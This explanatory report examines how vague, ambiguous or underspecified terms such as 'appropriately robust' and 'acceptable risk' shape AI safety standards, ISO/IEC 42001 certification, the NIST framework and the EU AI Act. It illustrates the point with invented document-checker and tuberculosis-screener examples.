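# Vague and precise technical terms in AI safety standards, audits and assurance claims

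## What makes a safety term precise, and how a compliance claim is built on it

Developers, auditors and regulators use a fairly small vocabulary to describe the safety of AI systems. They may call a model "robust" and its remaining risk "acceptable", or say that outside experts have "red-teamed" it (deliberately attacked it to find its weak points) and that an "independent" body has looked at the results. These words appear in standards, laws, audit reports and company announcements, and their meaning can differ between documents. A company that meets a loosely worded rule may therefore look more careful than it has been.

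People in the field treat this vocabulary as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and its priorities include harmonised terminology, measurable security baselines and protocols for auditing AI companies. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and audits, so they have a commercial interest in part of that list, which they disclose.

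A standard is a published document of requirements or guidance, agreed by a recognised body, that people can use to check a product or organisation. The best-known such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies that works closely with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A requirement is a statement in a standard that a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim conformity. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported verdict. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation conforms to a standard. An assurance claim is a broader kind of statement, backed by evidence, that an AI system or its developer has some property, such as being acceptably safe. A company can make an assurance claim without using a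 standard or an auditor.

### From a word to a reader's belief

Suppose the drafter of a standard writes a requirement that a system be "robust". Someone, perhaps the drafter, the developer or the auditor, turns that word into a criterion, a condition that evidence can meet or fail to meet, such as "at least 90% of labels correct on noisy images". A tester chooses the images and the noise and runs a test. An assessor compares the result with the criterion and reaches a verdict. The company then publishes a statement, usually much shorter than the verdict, and a buyer, official or journalist infers something about the system from it.

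Vagueness can enter at any of these points. If the requirement sets no threshold, whoever writes the criterion chooses one, and that may be the company being assessed. If the criterion leaves out the test conditions, the tester can choose easy ones. An assessor can write a vague finding such as "largely conforms". Even if every earlier step was precise, a press officer can shorten "91% correct on this image set, with noise of this strength" to "robust", and readers will fill in the missing details from their own idea of robustness.

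ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) gives guidance on drafting documents that others will check compliance against. It covers requirements, test methods and rules for the assessment itself. If a drafter supplies only the requirements, the assessor has to decide on the test methods and rules.

### Four faults

A term is vague when it has borderline cases because nobody has fixed a cut-off. If a rule forbids "significant" bias, for example, two careful people can disagree about whether a four-point gap in error rates between men and women breaks it.

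Ambiguity means that a term has two or more meanings and the text does not settle which one applies. In "The model passed its safety tests", "model" may mean the trained network alone or the finished product with its filters switched on. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found five different accounts of an "AI model" in a single 2024 memorandum from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many lawmakers borrow. These included a component of a system, a representation of something and a mapping from inputs to outputs. EU law gives model providers and system providers different duties, so the choice of meaning can determine who has to do what.

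A term is underspecified when its meaning is clear but it leaves out something needed to check it. For example, "The filter blocks 95% of harmful requests" is underspecified unless someone states which requests and languages the figure covers.

A test is valid to the degree that it measures the property it is named for. A multiple-choice "safety" exam that mainly rewards general knowledge lacks validity, even if its scores are exact. Some numerical thresholds have the same problem.

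A cut-off removes vagueness, a definition removes ambiguity, and extra conditions remove underspecification. Rewording does not fix an invalid test, which needs to be replaced.

### The standards bodies' own rules for wording

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives contains the rules for wording ISO and IEC standards. The current edition is the ninth, from 2021. ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date for a new edition of Part 1, which covers procedures. That edition still cites "Part 2:2021", according to slides from Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026).

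Under Part 2, a requirement states objectively verifiable criteria, and anyone who claims conformity must meet them without deviation. Drafters may include only verifiable requirements and may not use subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Appropriately robust" seems similarly subjective. In practice, a requirement is verifiable if two competent assessors, given the same evidence, should reach the same verdict.

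The Directives also give fixed meanings to certain verbs. In its summary for drafters, ISO reserves "shall" for "criteria to be fulfilled", "should" for "advice and guidance" and "may" for permission. An organisation can therefore ignore every "should" in a standard and still conform to it, and a customer who sees only the standard's name on a certificate cannot tell which safeguards the standard required and which it only recommended or permitted. A requirement that uses "shall" can also be weak. An auditor can verify "The developer shall consider testing against deliberate attack" by asking for the minutes of the meeting at which the developer considered it, but the developer can meet this requirement without running any test.

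Bertrand Meyer's *Effective Technical Definitions*, published in Communications of the ACM, criticises a 1998 IEEE standard for a similar definition of a requirement as something verifiable. The standard describes a requirement as "unambiguous, testable or measurable" and necessary for "acceptability", which it leaves to "consumers or internal quality assurance guidelines". Meyer argues that acceptability needs its own entry, explaining who decides it and how. He also argues that a definition should describe a thing without specifying how good it must be. An ambiguous requirement is still a requirement, just as a car's speed is still a speed when it exceeds the limit. This second objection applies equally to the Directives. Published standards do contain clauses that break the verifiability rule, and auditors still have to reach a verdict on them. It is safer to count these clauses as requirements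 and then ask which requirements are verifiable.

Definitions have a rulebook too. ISO's *Terminology work* (2022), better known by its number, ISO 704, is in its fourth edition. Unified Compliance's *Craft the definition to reflect the concept system*, an entry in a database of compliance rules, reproduces its clause 6.1, under which a definition "shall provide the essential characteristics" of a concept, so that nobody confuses it with its neighbours. Clause 6.5.3, also in Unified Compliance, begins "A definition shall describe the concept precisely" and continues "It should be neither too narrow nor too broad." (The word "precisely" has borderline cases of its own. Rules about wording do not escape the problem entirely.)

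ISO recommends that intensional definitions "should be used whenever possible". An intensional definition names the broader class and then the features that set the concept apart. ISO's example is the optical mouse, defined as a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors. Sun and colleagues read the standard as treating definition by a list of instances as inadequate, which slightly overstates its position, since ISO ranks lists lower but includes instructions for writing them.

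ISO 704 also warns against circular, inaccurate and negative definitions, and all three are easy to write for AI terms. "Robust: able to operate robustly" is circular. "Robust: accurate on test images" is inaccurate because it includes systems that fail when an image is slightly smudged. "Robust: not fragile" is negative and leaves "fragile" undefined. A better attempt might be "adversarial robustness: robustness against inputs that someone has designed to cause errors". Yet even a faultless definition of "robust" would leave "appropriately" undefined in the phrase "appropriately robust". ISO 704 can settle which property a clause is about, but the requirement has to specify how much of that property is enough.

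### An invented example: the document checker

Suppose a company sells an image classifier that sorts photographs of identity documents into genuine and forged. On a test set in which half the documents are forgeries, it labels 96% of clean images correctly, and 91% when random noise is added. When an attacker makes small changes to the pixels to mislead it, it labels 58% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The contract requires the product to be "appropriately robust", a phrase close to the EU AI Act's wording on robustness. An assessor could judge that requirement by any of the three scores.

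| Reading of "appropriately robust" | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% correct on clean images | 96% | Pass |
| Noise costs at most 5 percentage points | 5 points lost | Pass |
| Noise costs at most 3 percentage points | 5 points lost | Fail |
| The three scores average at least 80% | 81.7% | Pass |
| Better under attack than rival products, which score 45% | 58% | Pass |
| At least 90% correct under attack | 58% | Fail |

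Four of the six readings give a pass on the same facts. The two cut-offs for noise show vagueness. The choice between noise and attack is closer to ambiguity, because engineers use "robust" for both and a system can have one kind without the other. The clean-image reading lacks validity because it measures accuracy under ideal conditions, not robustness. The 58% is underspecified until someone states how strong the attack was and how many of the errors were forgeries that got through.

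Suppose a bank that wants to buy the product sees only the words "assessed as appropriately robust". Banks check identity documents because some people forge them, so the bank will naturally assume that the classifier holds up against forgers. It might expect accuracy near the 96% it saw in the demonstration, or about 40 errors in 1,000 images. Under attack, the classifier makes 420. Nobody has lied to the bank, and the assessor may have applied the five-point noise reading carefully.

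A verifiable requirement for this product could be "The classifier shall correctly label at least 90% of image set A after attack procedure B, with no pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255." Two assessors with the same results would agree that the product fails.

### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The example contains two easily confused complaints. The first is that the same facts can pass or fail depending on how an assessor reads a term. The second is that people who see a compliance statement infer more than anyone checked. Either can be true without the other. If the contract had fixed the five-point noise reading in advance, every assessor would have passed the product, but the word "robust" would still have misled the bank. If the contract had stayed loose but the company had printed all three scores on the first page, assessors might have disagreed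 while the bank understood the product.

The claim about verdicts is testable in a direct way. Give one file of evidence to several competent assessors, keep them apart, and compare what they conclude. Raw agreement flatters the result, though. If two assessors each pass 80% of systems, they will agree 68% of the time by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

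where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement of 84% would then give a kappa of 0.5, half of the possible improvement on luck. Low agreement supports the claim only if the wording is the cause, so the same assessors should also judge a tightly worded version of the clause. If they disagree just as much there, the trouble lies in their training or in the evidence. High agreement on the loose version would count against the claim for that term, and this could well happen where a profession has a settled habit of reading it one way. Published disputes, in which a developer and a critic read one clause differently, are weaker evidence. They show that two readings are possible, but people have reasons to report quarrels and few reasons to report agreement.

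To test the claim about readers, researchers could show people a compliance statement, ask what they think was tested, and compare their answers with the audit file. The claim fails for any audience whose answers match the file. A second group should see the same statement with the test conditions attached. If the second group makes fewer mistakes, the short wording was at fault. If both groups overestimate the testing equally, there is another cause, perhaps the mere presence of a certificate. The choice of readers also matters, because a procurement specialist may discount a word that a member of the public takes at face value.

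### The case for open terms

One good reason to leave a term open is that drafters cannot list what does not exist yet. The verifiable clause for the document checker, for example, sets a limit of 8 steps per pixel. A developer can train the classifier against exactly that attack and pass, and a forger can then defeat it with a patterned sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more. "Appropriately robust" would have covered the sticker. Sun and colleagues therefore advise drafters of legal definitions to describe what a technology does rather than how it works, and to leave detail to delegated standards, guidance and periodic reviews, which are easier to change than a statute. They propose both a broad conceptual definition of an AI model and an operational one, which they concede is much narrower and will age faster, though it is far easier to apply.

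The other reason is that deciding what score is acceptable takes judgement about how the system will be used. A score of 58% under attack is alarming in a bank's document checker but matters little in a program that sorts holiday photographs. A single threshold for both would be too lax for the first or needlessly strict for the second. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) use "vagueness" more broadly, to mean the lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe. They argue that mathematics alone cannot remove it, because the people a system affects may disagree about what safe operation would be. A developer who simply writes "90%" into the criterion decides this for them. The paper's proposed remedy is deliberation with those affected.

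These arguments are strong for the wording of a law or general standard but much weaker for the wording of a certificate. By the time an assessor signs, somebody has already decided what "appropriate" means for this product, and the technology exists and has test results. Sun and colleagues are interested in adaptable wording, but they also want officials without deep technical knowledge to be able to apply a legal definition, with each element tied to something they can observe or document. They add that open wording suits non-binding texts but causes difficulty once binding law borrows it. It therefore matters a good deal whether someone gives the open term a specific meaning before the verdict and leaves a record that outsiders can find. An assessor who writes "appropriate for sorting holiday photographs; not tested against attack" has used the discretion that an open term allows, while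 giving a bank enough information to know that it should look for another product.

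## Certified management systems: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It covers how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work but sets no performance levels for its products. Roughly speaking, a company can give an open term such as "acceptable risk" its own specific meaning and ask an auditor to check that it has done so.

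ISO (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out inspections and award certificates, as Anda Bologa explains in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Bologa adds that a certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. It does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

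### What the auditor checks

The organisation first decides how much of its work the management system will cover. Clause 4.3 of the text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), requires it to "determine the boundaries and applicability" of the system. It must consider its circumstances and what interested parties require, and write the scope down. A company with twenty AI products could include only two. CEPA reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

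Within that scope, the organisation has to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (clause 6.1.1), but the standard does not specify a threshold. The organisation has to "select appropriate AI risk treatment options" (6.1.3) and work out which controls those options need. An annex lists 38 controls to compare these against, and the organisation can leave out any of the 38 if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. The organisation also has to "determine" what to monitor and measure, and how (9.1).

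Unlike "appropriate", which is vague in the ordinary way, "determine" is precise enough that two auditors with the same files would nearly always agree on whether a company had determined what to measure. That part of the clause therefore passes the verifiability test in the ISO/IEC Directives. But it doesn't verify very much, because the company chooses the measure and meets this requirement even if it chooses badly.

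The standard also uses "performance" ambiguously. Under a note to the definition, the word covers both the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system, and readers must tell from context which one applies. Clause 9, "Performance evaluation", begins by requiring the organisation to evaluate the performance and effectiveness of the management system. A buyer who saw only the clause's title could easily think that someone had evaluated the AI.

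### Two firms with the same certificate

Suppose two firms sell the document checker from the earlier example, which correctly labels 96% of clean images but only 58% of those whose pixels a forger has altered. Both want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and they define the standard's open terms differently.

| What the standard asks for | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for acceptable risk (6.1.1) | Unacceptable if attackers get more than 5% of forgeries through | Unacceptable if managers rate the likely harm as "major" |
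| Appropriate treatment (6.1.3) | Retrains the model against attacks and sends doubtful documents to a person | Adds a warning to the user manual |
| What to monitor (9.1) | Monthly results under attack | Customer complaints |
| Criteria for verification measures (control A.6.2.4) | 90% correct under attack before release | 90% correct on clean images before release |

The first firm cannot release the product until it has improved it a great deal. The second firm can release it as it is.

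An auditor would have some grounds for challenging the second firm. The standard requires risk assessments that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" and that cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. A separate impact assessment must address foreseeable misuse, which for a forgery detector includes use by forgers. The firm must also verify that its treatment works, and a demanding auditor could ask how a warning in a manual would stop a forged passport. A more lenient auditor could note that the firm had identified the problem, recorded it and obtained management's approval for the remaining risk, which the standard requires. The verdict therefore depends on how the auditor interprets "appropriate" and "valid".

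Even if every auditor took the lenient view, a bank could not tell the two firms apart by their certificates, which would be to the same standard. The firms' differences are in the risk criteria and the statement of applicability. The standard requires the organisation to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a bank may have to ask for them, and the firm may refuse.

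This example shows what the wording permits, not how often auditors pass firms like the second one.

### How companies describe the certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had achieved certification "for our AI management system", which is accurate. The announcement also calls this "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. Under the corresponding control in the standard, an organisation defines and documents its verification and validation measures and specifies criteria for their use. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has such measures. They may well be rigorous, but the standard has no scale of rigour, so "rigorous" and "comprehensive" are the company's own words.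 Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, which refers users of its consumer plans to a different page.

Microsoft goes further in its announcement for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. It correctly introduces ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management systems, but then states that the models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", which describes the products as validated rather than the management system. IBM makes the same shift within two sentences. It first reports certification for the management system of its Granite models, and then writes that "the certification applies to IBM Granite language models".

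None of the three companies hides what the auditor examined, and a procurement specialist could work it out from any of their pages. But the claims clearly shift from the management process to the product, and ISO encourages this. Its page on the standard sets aside "the details of specific AI applications", yet lists as a benefit that the standard "ensures ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence". The standard cannot ensure this because it lets each organisation set its own risk criteria.

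Bologa's well-informed CEPA article first separates a sound process from a safe product, but concludes that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe". It also names OpenAI among the companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but not this one. OpenAI may have obtained it since or may not list it there, or Bologa may have confused the ISO numbers, as even specialists might. A handful of announcements and one article cannot establish what customers in general believe, but they show where a misunderstanding could start.

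### The NIST framework: "trustworthy" and "safe"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar ground in its AI Risk Management Framework, but there is no official certificate for following it. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST spent 18 months drafting it with feedback from government, industry and civil society, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), and released it in January 2023. NIST intends the voluntary framework for organisations of every size and sector.

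The NIST framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It explains "trustworthy" through seven characteristics, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists as safety; security and resilience; validity and reliability; fairness, which includes managing harmful bias; protection of privacy; accountability and transparency; and explainability and interpretability. The list covers what an organisation should consider, but doesn't specify how much of each characteristic is enough, or whether a system that does well on six and badly on the seventh is trustworthy.

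NIST borrows its definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC technical specification: under defined conditions, a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The definition is reasonable but underspecified until somebody supplies the conditions. For example, the document checker might be safe provided nobody attacks it.

NIST comes closest to setting a firm limit in a passage that *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes with strong approval. If a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until people can manage the risks sufficiently. One of NIST's examples, that severe harms are already occurring, is fairly easy to recognise. Another, that "catastrophic risks are present", would stop work on many advanced models if any small chance of catastrophe counts, but perhaps on none if the chance must be substantial.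 The passage also says only that work "should" stop, so a company could disagree and carry on. This is one reason *Affirmative safety* argues that the framework is no substitute for binding regulation.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. A court would have had to decide what counted as following a document that consists of advice. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes.

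### A line-by-line audit of the wording

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure how much damage loose wording could do. Five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist for organisations. They looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation implemented it as written. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the findings, although the paper's table of participants lists one of them only under academia.

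The researchers reported 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST document, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They attributed 60 to under-defined processes and 33 to ambiguous specifications, so missing or unclear instructions account for about two thirds of the total. The rest were unenforceable controls and weaknesses in data protection. The examples of vagueness are convincing. The NIST document refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without saying how often. The ICO toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias, and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection.

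The researchers agreed well about which passages raised a concern. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was between 0.84 and 0.90 for the three documents. Agreement that a passage is a problem does not show that two auditors would reach different verdicts about the same company. The experts' review gives a little support to the view that they would reach the same one. The experts rejected twelve concerns, nine of them about the NIST document, mostly because they thought competent professionals could follow the wording without creating a risk. The researchers had thought the ICO toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to act on, but after talking to the experts they accepted that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting the consultation.

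The paper illustrates the dangers with real incidents, but these cannot show that the documents caused any harm. For example, it illustrates ambiguity in the NIST document with a 2017 software bug at the internet company Cloudflare, which occurred six years before NIST published the framework.

#### Do the indices measure what their names claim?

The paper's headline percentages and indices have definitional problems of their own. The researchers give each concern a risk score by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). The Risk Severity Index is the average score, which was 10.54 for NIST, 10.10 for the ICO and 9.21 for ALTAI. That index is clear enough if one accepts the researchers' ratings, but the other three measures are harder to defend.

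The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is supposed to show the share of serious risks that a document leaves unaddressed. Its formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, but doesn't measure whether the document addresses any of them. If NIST fixed every minor concern and left the serious ones, the percentage would rise to 100%.

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a document's total risk score that comes from one cause. These shares add up to one, so their average is always one divided by the number of causes, whatever the ratings. The paper identifies four causes in the NIST and ICO documents and three in ALTAI, so the averages it reports are 0.25 and 0.33. It interprets ALTAI's higher average as a sign that its weaknesses are concentrated, but the average is higher only because ALTAI has fewer causes.

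The Attack Vector Potential Index is meant to capture exposure to attack. For each cause $c$, it multiplies the share of concerns by the share of risk, and adds up the products:

$$\text{AVPI} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \times \text{RCVS}_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of concerns with cause $c$, $n$ is the total number of concerns, and $\text{RCVS}_c$ is the root cause score. The result is high when most concerns share a cause, however few or trivial they are. A document with a single negligible concern would get the maximum score of 1, while one with 100 catastrophic concerns spread evenly over four causes would get 0.25. ALTAI is rated the most exposed because 19 of its 28 concerns are assigned the same cause. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three published scores to two decimal places, without using any information about risk.

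| | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 | 19 | 17 |
| Gap percentage recalculated from those counts | 62.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Gap percentage as published | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Attack index as published | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Sum of squared shares of concerns | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The published gap percentages do not follow from the paper's own counts. When recalculated from the counts in its text, the percentages for the three documents are almost equal, and the ICO toolkit's large lead disappears. The discussion section gives a different figure for NIST, 56.41%, and root cause scores of 8.50 and 5.79, although these scores are shares and cannot exceed 1. One possible cause is that the paper defines "high" in two ways. Under its formula, a likely problem of moderate severity is high, but under its risk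 matrix the same problem is medium. This is an example of the first complaint about vague terms, that the same facts can pass or fail under different readings.

The list of loosely worded passages is still useful, and anyone can check it against the documents. The indices look precise but add little information, and readers should not repeat the phrase "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The paper is more convincing when it concedes that none of the three documents was intended as a security standard. It complains that organisations use them as one anyway. That claim is about what readers of the documents infer, so it needs evidence about organisations, which a close reading of the text cannot supply.

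### Why the standards bodies leave the terms open

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and type, from a clinic that uses one diagnostic tool to a company that trains frontier models. Its introduction describes a need to balance governance against innovation, and explains that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes so that organisations can choose what suits them. NIST's framework is similarly general. The case for open terms is especially strong when organisations vary this much, since no single limit on acceptable risk would suit them all. Some companies value the flexibility. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video firm, told CEPA that standards had provided structure for AI-specific risk management, while "rigid, prescriptive regimes" struggled to keep up with the technology.

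This is a good answer to the objection that a management standard should contain safety thresholds. Other kinds of document can supply them. Europe's standards bodies are producing separate standards for the AI Act, and in July 2026 they published the first, on quality management. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) set ISO/IEC 42001 aside for a related reason. The standard governs how an organisation runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one component. They find that international risk management standards "frequently remain abstract", but credit them with a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes industries. For future standards on frontier AI, they recommend that developers justify their risk criteria and tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. In the document checker example, the second firm could still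 choose its own criterion, but it would have to explain why "major" harm was the right cut-off and how likely such harm was at 58% accuracy.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses inconsistent auditing more directly by adding AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules to judge how an organisation handles ethics, data quality and risk. IEC (2025) says the standard aims to help certifiers demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability". The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), notes that this certification market is new. Anthropic's certificate predates ISO/IEC 42006, and the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026.

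Better-trained auditors who spend enough time on a case should disagree less about whether a warning in a manual is an "appropriate" treatment, but they would still be judging the second firm largely against criteria it wrote itself. For the bank, the more relevant parts of ISO/IEC 42006 are probably the clauses on certification documents and on how clients may refer to their certification. The published standard also includes a certificate template in an optional annex. A certificate that listed the products in scope, and showed where to find the risk criteria and the excluded controls, would let a bank see the difference between the two firms without any change to ISO/IEC 42001.

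## "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, while the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates the product. Under Article 15, providers (roughly, the companies that put an AI system on the market) must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Because Article 15 is binding law, someone eventually has to decide what "appropriate" means for each system.

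The rest of the article narrows the question only a little. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. None of these paragraphs contains a threshold. "As resilient as possible" also fits badly with "appropriate". A provider can nearly always make a system slightly more resilient, so an assessor who took the phrase literally could fail almost any system, including one whose robustness was appropriate.

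Engineers often use "robust" to mean resistant to deliberate attack, but the Act classes inputs designed to make a model err as a cybersecurity matter. If the high-risk rules applied to the document checker from the earlier example, its five-point loss from random noise would fall under paragraph 4, on robustness, and its 58% accuracy under attack under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. A provider could truthfully report good results for "robustness" in the Act's sense and report the attack result elsewhere.

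### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU deliberately left the details out of the Act. Since 1985 it has tended to put only "essential requirements" into product laws and leave the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts the process by issuing a standardisation request. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies that had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. The committee writes a draft, the public can comment through the national bodies, and the members normally hold a formal vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the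 standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard with such a reference is a harmonised standard, and following it gives a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that it covers. Officials and standards bodies also use "harmonised" for drafts and for standards still waiting for a reference, but these give no such presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. Following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not give a presumption of conformity.

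This makes loose wording more serious in a harmonised standard than in ordinary guidance. Suppose a clause requires a provider to "select suitable robustness tests and achieve acceptable results", and the provider tests its product only against random noise. If the clause is in guidance, an authority can object that noise was the wrong test, and the provider still has to show that its product meets Article 15. If the clause is in a harmonised standard, the provider can argue that its choice of test satisfied the clause, and the authority has to prove that the product falls short of Article 15 anyway.

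The authority can argue in response that noise alone was never "suitable", so the provider did not follow the standard and cannot rely on the presumption. A vague clause therefore protects a provider less reliably than a precise one, and cautious companies have their own reasons to want precision. But the Commission's request to the standards bodies covers cases in which the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, where no outside assessor will raise this objection before the product goes on sale.

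Governments and the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard that does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023. It covers ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The ISO/IEC Directives place much the same condition on requirements.

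The standardisation request defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task for which its provider designed it. It distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", the share of answers that are correct, which is only one of several possible metrics. It also requires providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. Where justified, the standards must set out tools and metrics for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels".

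The entry on robustness is much less detailed. It requires only that the standards comprehensively cover every element of Article 15(4), so the drafters at JTC 21 received the phrase "as resilient as possible" more or less as the legislators wrote it.

The Commission plans to review the finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The Commission says the checklist calls for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of products, not the competence or resources of companies. A clause such as "the provider shall determine appropriate robustness criteria" would have difficulty passing.

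About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission did not say whether the drafts were too general or too detailed, so this is only modest evidence that they were vague.

### Robustness of what, and to what

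*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest criticism of the wording on robustness, arguing that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Researchers use the word for good scores on new data, resistance to attack, stable answers when someone swaps words in a text, and several other things. These uses share the idea that performance stays stable when something changes. An assessor therefore needs to know which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

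A technical report on neural networks, which the European standards bodies adopted from ISO and IEC, defines robustness, in the paper's paraphrase, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No real system could do that, so such a general definition settles little. The paper also uses the term "harmonised standard" loosely when it applies it to this report. A harmonised standard under the AI Act needs a reference in the Official Journal, and in February 2026 the Commission confirmed that no standard for the Act had one yet.

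Which performance measure should be robust depends on which errors matter. For a filter that selects videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would prioritise precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, even if the filter rejects some good ones. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop might prefer high recall, the share of shoplifters caught, and accept false alarms. Under new conditions, a filter's recall can drop sharply while its precision holds, or the reverse.

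For "to what", the paper separates deliberate manipulation from changes that arise naturally, such as noise, bad weather or a new population of users. It then identifies three "contextual drivers" that help to decide which changes matter:

- The use case covers the field, the task and the place where people will use the system. Attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread.
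- The data matter through their quantity, quality and type. Images suffer from blur and noise, while text suffers from typos and substituted words. Poor training data can also make a model look more robust than it is, because it resists weak attacks and fails against stronger ones.
- Models differ in what they are sensitive to. A common training technique called batch normalisation improves accuracy, for example, but makes some models easier to attack.

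#### A tuberculosis screener

One of the paper's examples is a neural network that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the kind of medical product that can count as high-risk under the Act. The figures below are invented. Suppose a company develops such a system in one country and sells it in another. In each country, the system screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The company allows no score to fall by more than 5 percentage points when conditions change.

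| Robustness of what | Robustness to what | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sick people above healthy ones | New population | 97% | 96% | Pass |
| X-rays labelled correctly | New population | 90.0% | 94.8% | Pass |
| Sick people caught | New population | 92% | 78% | Fail |
| Sick people caught | Older X-ray machine | 92% | 89% | Pass |
| Sick people caught | Deliberate changes to pixels | 92% | 31% | Fail |

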